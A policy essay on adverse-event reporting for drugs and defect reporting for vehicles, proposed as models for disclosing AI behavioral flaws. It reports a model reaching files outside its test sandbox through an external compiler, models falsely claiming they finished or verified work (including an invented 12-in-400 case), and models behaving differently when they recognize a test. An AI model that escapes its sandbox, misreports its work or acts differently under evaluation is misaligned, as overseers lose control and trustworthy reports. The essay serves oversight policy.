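# Drug side-effect and vehicle defect reporting as models for disclosing AI behavioral flaws

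## Reporting a danger sign and reporting a harm

Safety reporting laws require a company to tell a government agency, by a fixed date, about harm its product may have caused or evidence that the product is dangerous. Drug makers and carmakers have worked under such laws for decades, and since 2021 the makers and operators of automated vehicles in the United States have had to report certain crashes. Each industry has these rules for much the same reasons. The company sees the evidence first, it may have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and the people at risk cannot find out for themselves.

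Developers of advanced AI now face a similar problem. When they test their models, before and after release, they sometimes find that a model tends to deceive its users, sabotage a task or disobey instructions. Often the behavior hasn't hurt anyone yet. Few laws require developers to tell anyone what they find, and it is unclear what a law should require, because a tendency seen in a test is different in kind from a crash or a death.

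### Harms, near misses and propensity findings

Deciding what to report is easy when harm has occurred, as when a patient dies, a tire bursts and a car rolls over, or an AI agent wipes a hospital's records. Most official definitions of an AI incident start with harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, defines an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the European Union's AI Act follows the same pattern, since its "serious incident" is essentially one where the harm has already occurred.

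*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies an engineering method for tracing accidents to failures of control, defines a near miss as an unplanned event that causes no loss but could have done so under different conditions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one AI model, describes a good example. An outside partner was testing Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The model could send code to a compiler outside the sandbox, and in one of thousands of trials it used the compiler to fetch files that it should not have been able to reach. In theory, the same hole would have let it run any code. It altered nothing outside the test, and the partner, who has since closed the hole, classed the incident as borderline. Near-miss reporting is useful because one odd event prompts people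 to look for others. In this case, the partner searched its earlier records and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same thing on the same test.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) finds that security-critical sectors count near misses and other precursors of harm as incidents. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for instance, includes some malfunctions that injure no one. For AI, however, Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, although *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) calls them a valuable source of learning. Definitions of an AI incident also differ. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts any alleged "harm or near harm event", whereas the OECD uses a separate category, "hazard", for circumstances that could plausibly lead to an incident.

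A propensity finding is evidence that an AI model tends to behave in a dangerous way, rather than evidence that it can. The developer has no victim, place or date to report, only how often the model behaved that way under particular conditions. Stretching the OECD's term "hazard" to cover such findings would achieve little in practice, because the OECD's monitor, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes it, draws its cases from clusters of news articles, and results kept in a company's files don't make the news. California's law on advanced AI covers some deception that has injured nobody, but it excludes deception seen in a test designed to bring it out.

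A near miss can be hard to distinguish from a propensity finding. The sandbox escape was an event that happened at a particular time, through a hole that someone could fix. It also gives a rate when counted against the thousands of trials in which nothing similar happened, but that rate is very uncertain because it rests on a single case.

### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a planned test of a model, often in a staged situation, that counts how often the model behaves in a given way. For most of the field's history, evaluators counted successes. Such tests measure capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account in which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Propensity concerns what a system does when nobody has arranged for it to try. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*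 (2026) informally describes it as what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. Any good language model can write a convincing lie on request, but capability testing cannot establish whether it will lie to its own user, unasked, about its own work.

Capabilities and propensities also affect performance differently. Standard capability models come from item response theory, the statistics behind school examinations. In the simplest version, a subject of ability θ facing a task of difficulty b succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−b)), so more ability always helps. With propensities, both too little and too much can cause failure. An assistant with too little aversion to risk will gamble with a client's money, and one with too much will never finish the job. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) therefore models success as likely when a propensity lies between a lower and an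 upper bound that depend on the task, and less likely outside them. Using new tests of four propensities, including risk aversion, the paper found that differences in propensity caused predictable differences in performance between systems with similar capabilities. A propensity score on its own therefore means little until someone has specified the tasks and the range of behavior acceptable in them. For lying about safety checks, the acceptable range is as near to never as possible, but interpreting the score still requires knowing the tasks.

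Anthropic, for example, gets such numbers from an automated behavioral audit. Its staff start from about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. In each session, a second AI model investigates the one being tested. It plays the user, supplies tools or simulates their results, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model then reads the record and scores the tested model's behavior on several dozen dimensions, including "false completion claims", in which the model describes a task as complete, successful or verified when it is not. Each tested model goes through about 4,100 sessions.

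Anthropic warns that the absolute size of the resulting scores depends on the choice of scenarios, so they are mainly useful for comparing one model with another. Staged situations may not unfold as real ones do, most of the sessions are in English, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Audits can also miss rare behavior. A model that does something dangerous once in 10,000 sessions may do it many times a day in wide use, yet an audit of 4,100 sessions has about a two-in-three chance of missing it. Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviors are too rare to characterize well with any feasible number of sessions.

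### How findings reach the public now

Most of what outsiders know about how AI models tend to behave comes from system cards, the technical reports that developers publish with new models. Anthropic publishes one with each release, along with periodic risk reports that cover all its models. The August 2026 risk report describes them as of July 15. One system card includes both good and bad results, among them a slight regression in overall misaligned behavior compared with Claude Opus 5, another recent model. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations for that card itself but also used outside testers.

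Developers largely decide what goes into such documents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists propensities separately from capabilities as a source of serious risk, according to a summary by the law firm BCLP, yet coverage varies enormously. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model, warns that unsafe propensities tend to emerge unpredictably as models grow, but it reports only one propensity test, on honesty. Campsie, Hall and wisdom complain in *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (2026) that developers often test different things, and that those who report the same benchmark may use different versions, tools or settings. Some developers publish almost no results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) relays a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that 31 of 857 models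 from nine leading Chinese companies had a published safety result that could be matched to the model, and only nine of those had it by launch. The count covers only published results, and the companies may have run other tests in private.

Selective reporting is harder to notice than a failure to report. Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, access to many of its internal discussions and had it review a near-final draft of the card's alignment section, which covers behavioral flaws in the newer model. Mythos 5 found the draft accurate and unusually candid, but had reservations about "selection rather than accuracy". Staff had grouped the sandbox escape with two other observations of worrying resourcefulness, and the card covered those two only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that it needed a third party's approval to describe them and that it thought them less concerning. A company's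 own model is hardly an independent auditor, but the exchange shows how an honest document can leave readers knowing less than the staff.

Outside reviewers are more critical of system cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by a Norwegian research center, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, and that the card gave declines in safety little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. It found similar limitations in cards from OpenAI and Google. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card for a later model, Mythos 5.2, gives little or no estimate of how much the model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior. Complaints like these stem from decisions that readers of a card cannot see. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See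 the Choices*, observes that nothing compels developers to disclose, as decisions, what they accept as a conclusive evaluation or when they stop testing.

According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), California's law relies on companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to check. This is a sensible way to learn about a technology that only its makers understand well. But developers publish a system card when they release a model, and they may discover a dangerous tendency months later, when millions of people are already using the model.

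### Three systems that already exist

Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that testing before release cannot reveal every serious risk, that companies hold most of the information about what happens after release, and that government should collect this information through a reporting system like those in other fields. The proposal concerns failures in use, but three existing systems are worth examining as models for reporting test findings as well.

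The oldest of these reporting systems covers drugs. In the United States, it requires companies that sponsor drug trials or sell approved drugs to report to the Food and Drug Administration. The reports are based on adverse events. An adverse event is any harmful medical occurrence in a person who took a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. Lawmakers and regulators needed a way to detect rare reactions. A trial with 3,000 patients will probably miss a reaction that affects one in 20,000, and a doctor who sees a single case cannot tell whether the drug caused it. Pooled reports can yield a signal, which is information suggesting a new or changed risk, strong enough to justify investigation but not to prove the cause.

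Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000 after fatal failures of Firestone tires. Under its early warning rules, makers of vehicles, tires and some equipment, such as child seats, must periodically send information on claims, complaints and field reports, much of it as counts, to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety agency. A single burst tire doesn't show that a design is defective. Before the act, the companies had enough separate complaints and claims to suggest a pattern, but the agency did not, and Congress wanted it to see such patterns sooner.

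NHTSA's crash reporting order, Standing General Order 2021-01, is narrower. It requires the companies it names to report crashes that meet certain conditions. These companies make or operate vehicles that drive themselves or that have advanced driver assistance, which a human must still supervise. NHTSA issued the order because the new technology was spreading on public roads and the agency had no prompt, consistent record of crashes in which these systems were engaged.

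Of the three, the crash order is tied most closely to events. Carmakers must submit complaints even when nobody was hurt, and drug sponsors must report some danger signs from animal and laboratory studies. Those danger signs are perhaps the closest equivalent to a propensity finding.

### An invented case, and five choices

Suppose a developer gives its model 400 test tasks, each requiring it to run certain safety checks before handing over its work. In 12 of them, the model states that it ran the checks when it did not. The model is already in wide use, but the developer knows of nobody the behavior has harmed.

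The case is invented, but the behavior is plausible. During the training of Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic classifier that flags only clear-cut cases found that the model's account of its work contradicted what it had done in 0.18 percent of episodes on one set of tasks. The invented model's rate is 3 percent. If the 400 tasks are a fair sample of their kind, the true rate for such tasks is probably between about 1.7 and 5.2 percent. The test alone is not enough to determine whether the rate among real customers is higher or lower. If customers give the model 100,000 such tasks a day and it behaves as it did in the test, it will give 3,000 false assurances daily. A near miss occurs if a colleague notices a missing check just before a faulty product ships, and a harm occurs if the product ships and injures someone. Until one of these happens, the developer has a propensity finding, and anyone drafting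 a law to cover it must make five choices.

1. The trigger is the fact or event that creates the duty to report. It could be one false statement, a rate above some line, or a judgment by the developer that the behavior is dangerous.
2. The clock start is the moment from which the deadline runs. A crash has an obvious one. Here the candidates include the day the test ran, the day an engineer read the 12 records, and the day a manager accepted that they were no glitch. Even for ordinary incidents the matter is unsettled: Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's draft form separates an incident's start, end and detection without formally defining them.
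3. The deadline may be a matter of days, for an expedited report on a single serious matter, or the finding may wait for a periodic summary. While it waits, customers go on using the model.
4. The content depends on what the report is for. Sidhu and colleagues found no consensus on whether an incident report should support a full analysis of causes or merely identify cases that deserve investigation. At the least, "12 false statements" is useless without the 400, and an agency would also want an exposure count, the amount of real use by which to divide any reports from customers.
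5. Enforcement covers penalties, inspections, protection for employees who speak up, and whatever else makes a company comply. It has to reach back before the finding itself, because a developer that never runs the 400 tasks has nothing to report.

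## How drug makers report side effects and early danger signs

Drug companies report side effects under one set of rules for drugs on sale and another for drugs in trials, because they have different information at each stage. A company selling a drug hears about patients it has never met, often from people with incomplete information, and must report what it hears without first deciding whether the drug was to blame. A company running a trial has the patients' records and often a comparison group, so it must judge whether the drug is a plausible cause before it reports.

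### One report on a drug already on sale

Suppose a pharmacist calls a drug company's contractor-run helpline on March 2 to report that a 58-year-old woman is in the hospital with liver failure, six weeks after she started taking the company's drug. The call provides the four elements of a valid report: an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspect drug and an adverse event. A company that has all four must prepare and submit an individual case safety report, according to *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance* by Ball and Dal Pan (2022) of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

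Each element is easy to satisfy. Regulators in several regions have agreed on the current international standard, the *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), which the European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes. Under it, one detail such as age, sex or initials is enough to show that the patient exists. The reporter may stay anonymous as long as the company knows there is a real person. But the report must concern an individual. If the pharmacist had said only that "a few patients" had liver trouble, the company would have had to ask for more information before it had a case to report. A social media username with no other details doesn't qualify either.

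The guideline counts the deadline from "day zero", the date when anyone working for the company, including contractors, has enough information to recognize the four elements. A message waiting in a contractor's inbox therefore doesn't delay the deadline. The US rule, 21 CFR 314.80, allows 15 calendar days from the company's initial receipt of the information, so the report on the woman's liver failure is due by March 17. The rule's text as of July 2026 is in eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations.

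This deadline applies only to events that are both serious and unexpected. An event is serious if it causes death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect, or if a patient may need treatment to prevent one of these. It is unexpected if the drug's label does not list it, or lists only something milder or less specific. For example, liver failure is unexpected if the label mentions only raised liver enzymes. The company must report the liver failure even if viral hepatitis may have caused it.

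The company must also investigate. If the hospital sends biopsy results on March 20, the company has until April 4 to file a follow-up report. If it cannot get more information, it must keep a record of its attempts. The first report can therefore be incomplete, which makes a short deadline workable.

In the European Union, Directive 2001/83/EC gives companies 15 days to report a serious suspected reaction, whether or not the label mentions it, and 90 days to report a non-serious one that occurred in the EU. European regulators therefore hear quickly about serious reactions that are already known, which may help them notice when one becomes more common, but they have more reports to read.

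In the United States, companies submit most other reports on a marketed drug in periodic summaries, quarterly for the first three years after approval and annually after that. Quarterly summaries are due within 30 days after the quarter ends, and annual ones within 60 days after the anniversary of approval. Under the annual schedule, a mild rash reported to the company just after an anniversary may take about 14 months to reach FDA. The summary includes the individual cases, an analysis of the interval's 15-day reports, and what the company has done in response, such as changing the label or starting a study. In the EU, companies analyze new signals in periodic safety update reports.

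Some reports on marketed drugs involve no injury. Under eCFR's *Other postmarketing reports*, a US company has three working days to send a "field alert" about certain problems with drugs it has distributed, such as contamination or a mix-up of labels. The international guideline also covers near misses, such as when a nurse catches a wrong dose before it reaches anyone. If national rules require a report of a near miss, the company can submit it without an identifiable patient.

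FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if the company fails to keep records or make reports. But under the rule, filing a report does not count as admitting that the drug caused the event, and the company can still deny that it did.

### Serious, unexpected and suspected

Testing a new drug on people in the United States normally requires an investigational new drug application, or IND, in effect with FDA. The company or institution responsible for the trial is its sponsor. Under 21 CFR 312.32 (eCFR, *IND safety reporting*), the sponsor must quickly notify FDA and every investigator to whom it supplies the drug of any adverse event that is serious, unexpected and suspected to be caused by the drug.

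"Serious" means much the same as it does for marketed drugs, and an event counts as serious if either the sponsor or the investigator considers it so. Since an experimental drug has no label, whether an event is "unexpected" depends on the investigator brochure, which tells the trial's doctors what the sponsor knows about the drug. A reaction common to a class of drugs is still unexpected if the brochure does not mention it for the drug under test.

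The third part of the test is the hardest to apply. An adverse event is "suspected" if there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it, which the rule defines as evidence suggesting a causal relationship. A single case of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction, is enough evidence because the condition is rare and strongly associated with drugs. One or a few cases may also be enough for an event with no special link to drugs, if it is otherwise uncommon among the people taking the drug. The rule gives a ruptured tendon as an example.

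To tell whether a drug contributes to a common illness, sponsors need to compare volunteers who take it with those who don't. If an elderly volunteer in a heart trial has a heart attack, nobody can tell from that one case whether the drug contributed. But if 20 of 1,000 volunteers on the drug have heart attacks and only 6 of 1,000 on a placebo do, the sponsor has evidence and must report it to FDA. For the same reason, sponsors normally follow the trial's plan for reporting deaths or other outcomes the trial is designed to count, rather than reporting each one individually.

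The sponsor, not the doctor who saw the patient, judges whether the drug caused the reaction. Meredith Chuk, an FDA medical officer, defended this arrangement in Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Perspective on Safety Reporting of Serious Adverse Events* (2017), arguing that the sponsor has seen the drug's effects across all its trials. That is true, but the sponsor also has the most to lose if the drug turns out to be dangerous. The rule limits the sponsor's discretion somewhat by giving examples of sufficient evidence and by requiring each report to list earlier reports of similar reactions and analyze the new one in light of them.

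A sponsor must notify FDA of an unexpected fatal or life-threatening suspected reaction within 7 calendar days of first receiving the information. It has 15 calendar days to submit other reports, counted from when it determines that the information qualifies for reporting. The EU also sets limits of 7 and 15 days for trials, according to EMA's *ICSR compliance notifications*.

### Danger signs before anyone is hurt

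Under 21 CFR 312.32(c)(1)(iii), a sponsor must report any findings from animal or in vitro testing "that suggest a significant risk in humans exposed to the drug", even if no volunteer has been harmed. In vitro tests use cells, tissue or chemicals outside a living body. As with a propensity finding, the evidence comes from a planned test and the harm is predicted.

Suppose a sponsor gives its drug to 50 rats for two years, at a dose that produces about the blood levels expected in patients. Nine of the rats develop liver tumors, compared with one of 50 untreated rats. None of the 300 people taking the drug in a trial has cancer, but that is weak evidence of safety because a tumor can take many years to appear. If the sponsor had to wait for a human case, hundreds of people might go on taking a carcinogen.

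The rule's examples of what a sponsor must report are cancer, damage to genes, damage to a developing fetus, and significant harm to an organ at or near the exposure expected in humans. Only the organ example refers to dose, because almost any drug is poisonous in large enough amounts. Kidney damage in dogs at 100 times the human dose may have little bearing on patients, but the same damage at twice the human dose is alarming. The rule sets no minimum number of affected animals for any of the four. The word "suggest" allows for the possibility that rats and people respond differently.

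FDA added a practical guide to what counts as a significant risk. A reportable finding would ordinarily lead the sponsor to change the trial's protocol, the brochure, the consent form that volunteers sign, or some other part of how it runs the trial. In the rat example, a sponsor that adds a cancer warning to the consent form can hardly argue that the tumors were too uncertain to report. The guide works less well when a sponsor changes nothing, because the sponsor can cite its own inaction as evidence that the finding was minor. This is presumably why the rule uses the word "ordinarily" and does not make a change in the trial a condition of reporting.

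A sponsor must report a qualifying result whether it comes from its own laboratory, a university or a competitor. It must also promptly review all safety information it receives, including unpublished papers and reports from foreign regulators. FDA's *Guidance for Industry and Investigators Safety Reporting* (2011) covers animal and laboratory results under the same heading as findings from human studies that suggest a significant risk, such as a pooled analysis of several trials.

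Because there is no patient to describe, the sponsor submits its overall findings as a narrative rather than on a case form. It sends the narrative to the investigators as well as to FDA, so the doctors giving the drug to volunteers learn of the danger directly. FDA can request any further data it considers necessary, and the sponsor must supply them within 15 days.

The rule's weak point is that the 15 days begin only when the sponsor determines that the finding is reportable. In the rat study, a pathologist might notice the first tumors in January, a statistician might compare the groups in February, and a safety committee might reach its conclusion in April. The sponsor would then still have 15 days to report. Some delay is reasonable, since nine tumors mean little until someone has counted those in the untreated rats. But the rule requires only a prompt review, with no set number of days,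 and FDA would have to reconstruct the company's internal discussions to show that it had unnecessarily delayed the review.

After approval, the US duty to report animal and laboratory findings becomes weaker. The 15-day rule for marketed drugs covers only adverse events in humans. Under 21 CFR 314.81, new toxicology results from animals and laboratories go into the annual report, although a company still testing the drug under an IND remains bound by the trial rule. The international guideline recommends that companies tell regulators "as soon as possible" about significant, unanticipated findings of this kind. The FDA announced its final version of the guideline, *E2D(R1) Post-Approval Safety Data* (2026), in March of that year, but FDA guidance is generally not binding. The firm deadline for animal findings may therefore lapse after approval, when the number of people taking a drug can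 grow from a few hundred to millions.

### The EU's fast channel

European guidance has a separate procedure for urgent problems with marketed drugs, whatever the source of the evidence. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) defines an emerging safety issue as a problem that a company considers urgent because it could greatly change the balance of a drug's risks and benefits, or affect public health, and might require prompt action by regulators. Examples include an unexpectedly high death rate in a new study and a foreign regulator's decision to suspend the drug.

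The company should notify EMA and the relevant national authorities in writing within three working days of establishing that a problem meets this definition. It describes the problem, its sources and any action taken or planned, and attaches any documents it already has. The authorities then assess the urgency and agree on the next steps. A less urgent signal may go through several stages. The company first checks whether the evidence justifies further analysis. A designated national regulator then has 30 days to decide whether to confirm the signal, and an EU committee then sets its priority.

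Under the guideline, companies should keep less urgent matters out of the fast channel so that they do not "saturate" it. The channel works only if regulators believe each message needs attention, but the request also gives a hesitant company a respectable reason to hold back. The three-day deadline starts when the company itself concludes that the issue is urgent, so a company cannot miss the deadline while it is still deciding.

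These deadlines generally start when the company receives information from outside, such as a phone call about a patient. But if a report is triggered by a conclusion the company must draw from data, the deadline starts when the company draws that conclusion.

| What the company reports | When the clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US, marketed drug: serious and unexpected adverse event | Company first receives the information | 15 calendar days |
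| US, marketed drug: most other adverse events | End of the quarter, or anniversary of approval | 30 or 60 days |
| US, marketed drug: certain faults in distributed products | Company receives the information | 3 working days |
| EU, marketed drug: serious suspected reaction | Company learns of the case | 15 days |
| EU, marketed drug: non-serious suspected reaction in the EU | Company learns of the case | 90 days |
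| EU, marketed drug: emerging safety issue | Company establishes that the issue meets the definition | 3 working days |
| US, trial: unexpected fatal or life-threatening suspected reaction | Sponsor first receives the information | 7 calendar days |
| US, trial: other serious and unexpected suspected reaction | Sponsor determines that it qualifies | 15 calendar days |
| US, trial: animal or laboratory finding | Sponsor determines that it qualifies | 15 calendar days |

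### What changed in 2025 and 2026

These deadlines have stayed the same despite frequent revisions to the reporting rules. The new international guideline mainly clarifies how companies should handle reports from sources such as social media, market research and patient support programs. It took effect in the EU on March 18, 2026, and EMA's *EU implementation strategy of ICH E2D(R1) Guideline* (2026) gave companies until September 18 to adapt.

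The EU also amended its rules on how companies run their safety departments. Companies used to record any departure from their own procedures in a master file, but since February 2026 they have had to record only major or critical ones, according to *Pharmacovigilance Legislative Framework*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox. EMA's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026) explains the end of a pilot in which companies searched the EU's own database of reports for signals. Parts of the 2017 guideline on signals are therefore out of date. EMA planned to update it in the second quarter of 2026, but in August its *Good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* web page still listed the revisions as planned.

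The main change in the United States was a new database, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which FDA launched on March 11, 2026, as PharmTech's *How FDA's New Adverse Event Tool Affects Drug Manufacturers* (2026) reported. It is to replace seven older databases. According to FDA, these each year handled about 6 million reports on drugs, vaccines, medical devices, foods and other products, and cost about $37 million to run. FDA used to publish drug reports quarterly. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the new updates as "near real-time", with AI tools helping to digitize reports and remove private details.

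FDA now publishes reports sooner after receiving them, but companies' deadlines for submitting them have not changed. FDA still publishes *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, a quarterly list of possible dangers its staff have found in the reports. It also plans to use the new system for complaints from consumers and whistleblowers.

### Late reports and missing reports

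Companies usually meet the 15-day deadline. A 2015 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, summarized in *10% of Adverse Drug Events Reported Miss Deadline*, examined more than 1.6 million reports of serious and unexpected events that manufacturers had sent to FDA. It found that 9.94 percent, or about 160,000, arrived late. Reports involving a patient's death were more likely to be late.

That association does not prove that companies deliberately held back bad news. Fatal cases may take longer to document, and lawyers may want to read them first. Neither reason excuses a late report under the rule, which lets a company send an incomplete report and follow it up. The study probably understates the problem, because companies supply the dates on which they received the information, and the data exclude reports that were never sent.

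Most drug side effects appear to go unreported. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated the share of known reactions that never reached a reporting system. The median estimate was 94 percent, and half of the estimates lay between 82 and 98 percent. The studies used different methods and counted different kinds of reaction, so the median is not a universal rate, but even at 82 percent, fewer than one reaction in five would be reported.

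Companies don't cause most of this loss. They can report only what they learn, and they depend on patients, who may not connect a symptom with a pill, and on busy doctors. Reminders don't seem to help much. In a randomized Swedish study, *Impact of information letters on the reporting rate of adverse drug reactions*, some health care units received repeated one-page letters about reporting and others did not. The letters had no detectable effect on the total number of reports, although the units that received them sent more of the reports that Swedish rules called for.

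### Too many reports

In clinical trials, by contrast, sponsors see almost everything that happens to their volunteers, and for years they sent the FDA large numbers of reports that no one could use. In cancer trials, for example, many volunteers are gravely ill, so a single death or infection rarely reveals anything about the drug.

FDA tried to reduce the number of expedited reports with its *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2010), the rule that gave the three-part test its present form and took effect in March 2011. CTTI's *Safety Reporting Meeting Summary* (2021) recounts that sponsors were to stop sending expedited reports of individual cases in which there was little reason to blame the drug. They were to look for common events by comparing groups of patients instead. Senior FDA officials predicted at the time that the rule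 would improve the quality of reports.

It did not have that effect in cancer medicine, at least not at first. FDA staff under Jonathan Jarow and Sean Khozin randomly sampled 160 expedited reports that companies had submitted in 2015. Mezher's *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (2016) states that only 38 of them met all three criteria. Of those, 16 described events that doctors would anticipate in such patients anyway, which left 22 informative reports, or 14 percent of the sample. More than half of the 160 reports described events already listed in the sponsor's own documents, even though checking those lists is the easiest part of the test.

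With a sample of 160, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 20 percent, which is low even at the top of the range. FDA's cancer office received an average of 17,686 safety reports a year from 2006 to 2014. That is about 70 each working day, of which perhaps ten would have been useful if the 14 percent held for all of them. The number of expedited reports had risen slightly since the rule. Chuk said the volume made real signals much harder to detect and took up the time of clinical researchers and ethics review boards.

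Jarow complained that sponsors "pull the fire alarm" too often, according to Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says*. The review attributed over-reporting to fear of liability, differences between countries' rules, and uncertainty about when a difference between groups of patients is large enough to report. Sending a needless report does a company little harm, but a company that holds back a report that later proves important may end up in court. The first two explanations would apply to any industry that sells a risky product in many countries.

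The review concerned adverse events in patients, so it does not show whether sponsors also send too many animal and laboratory findings, or too few. The study of late reports does not show this either. The reporting of these findings is the part of the system most relevant to AI testing.

FDA has since relied more on instruction than on new legal duties. Its staff contacted sponsors individually and showed them examples of their own uninformative reports. FDA also drafted guidance on how a sponsor should review safety data from all its trials together before deciding what to send. In its final guidance, FDA states that a sponsor must check all three criteria before submitting a report, according to RAPS's *FDA finalizes safety reporting guidances*. Ball and Dal Pan describe attempts to use software to find side-effect reports on marketed drugs that contain too little information to judge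 cause. The best programs scored above 0.80 on a scale that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. That was not good enough for FDA to do without human readers.

Chuk said in 2017 that sponsors who had invested in following the 2010 rule had "seen a drastic reduction" in the number of reports they submitted, but gave no figures. If so, the rule's definitions were workable, but many companies lacked the staff and the confidence to decide that an event did not need reporting.

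## How carmakers report possible defects since the Firestone tire failures

Vehicle and tire makers in the United States have two duties to report safety problems. The larger ones must file early warning reports with NHTSA every quarter, whether or not they believe anything is wrong. Any manufacturer that decides its product has a safety defect must also notify the agency within five working days. Before 2000, manufacturers had only the duty to report defects, and a company could delay deciding that a defect existed while evidence accumulated, which is roughly what happened with Firestone's tires.

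### Who knew what about the tires

In 1990 Firestone began making the ATX tire for Ford's new sport utility vehicle, the Explorer. The ATX and its successor, the Wilderness AT, were prone to tread separation, in which the tread and the outer steel belt peel away from the rest of the tire. At high speed this could make the driver lose control, and Explorers often rolled over. NHTSA's *Engineering Analysis Report and Initial Decision Regarding EA00-023* (2001) found that the tires generally failed only after several years of use, so millions were on the road before many had failed.

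Firestone had most of the evidence about its tire failures and no duty to volunteer any of it. The company began receiving large numbers of claims in 1996, according to the House Committee on Commerce (2000) in its report on the bill that became the TREAD Act. Several Arizona state agencies also complained that year. According to a chronology by the campaign group Public Citizen, Firestone sent six engineers to investigate and then blamed abuse or low tire pressure. In early 1998 Firestone thickened the strip of rubber that keeps cracks from spreading between the steel belts, and in 1999 it restored another layer to its original thickness after becoming concerned that it was too thin. These changes don't prove that Firestone thought its older tires were dangerous, since manufacturers improve their products all the time. But by about February 2000 the company had recorded 193 injury claims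 and 2,288 property damage claims and was defending 66 lawsuits, according to NHTSA in the Federal Register (2001).

Ford's dealers in the Middle East began reporting tire failures in mid-1997. In August 1999 Ford offered to replace tires in the Persian Gulf region, explaining that local conditions could cause the tread to separate, and over the next nine months it made similar offers in Malaysia, Thailand and Venezuela. The law required Ford to tell NHTSA about such offers if it made them in the United States, but not if it made them abroad. Rothberg, Bass and Thompson report in *Firestone Tire Recall* (2001) that Ford testified it did not know the tires were defective until July 2000, when Firestone gave it confidential claims data. Carmakers' warranties do not normally cover tires, so Ford had not seen the kind of warranty claims that would have alerted it if one of its own parts were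 failing.

NHTSA knew far less than either company. From March 1990 to February 2000, it received about 46 complaints about the tires, of which Firestone had sold some 47 million. It was screening 40,000 to 50,000 complaints a year about all vehicles and equipment at the time, so perhaps one in 10,000 concerned these tires.

In July 1998 the insurer State Farm emailed NHTSA about 21 possible ATX failures over six and a half years, 14 of them on Explorers. It phoned a year later to warn that the number was growing, according to *Don't TREAD on Me* (McDonald, 2001), a law review article by a Volkswagen lawyer. That many cases from a single insurer, mostly on one model, should have been enough for NHTSA to ask Firestone for its own figures, but the agency did not act. Firestone did not treat State Farm's claims as a warning either. Insurance Journal (2000) reported that the insurer had only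 asked for reimbursement for its policyholders, and a Firestone spokeswoman denied that the company had ever received a formal report of a problem.

On February 7, 2000, the Houston television station KHOU reported on fatal crashes involving Firestone tires. Complaints to NHTSA multiplied, and the agency opened an initial inquiry in March and a formal investigation on May 2, by which time it had 90 reports alleging 33 crashes and four deaths. The agency said that until then it had lacked the documentation to justify an investigation and had been reviewing hundreds of complaints about other tires.

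Once Ford and Firestone analyzed the claims data together that summer, they found within weeks that tires of one size, and tires from one factory in Decatur, Illinois, accounted for a disproportionate share of the failures. On August 9 Firestone announced a recall of 14.4 million tires, about 6.5 million of them still in use. By September 2001 NHTSA's database contained reports linking the recalled tires and similar ones to 192 deaths, including any that occurred after the investigation began.

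NHTSA also used the claims data to assess Wilderness tires that Firestone had not recalled. Fewer of these had failed, which would have made them look safe in a simple count, but they were also newer. When the agency compared tires after similar periods of use, it found that those from two other factories were failing at rates similar to the recalled ones. In October 2001, it made an initial decision that about 3.5 million more tires were defective, and Firestone agreed to replace them (McDonald 2004, *Separations, Blow-Outs, and Fallout*).

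### The gaps Congress tried to close

The House committee concluded that NHTSA had too little data and had failed to use the data it had. Congress passed the *Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act* (2000) in October, two months after the recall. Most of the Act's reporting provisions correspond to something that had gone wrong in the Firestone case.

Ford's foreign tire replacements led to the most specific reporting requirement. A manufacturer must now tell NHTSA within five working days of deciding to conduct a safety recall or other safety campaign abroad, or of receiving notice that a foreign government has ordered one. This applies if the manufacturer offers an identical or substantially similar product in the United States. Had this rule existed in August 1999, NHTSA would probably have heard about the tires in the Gulf almost nine months before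 it opened its investigation.

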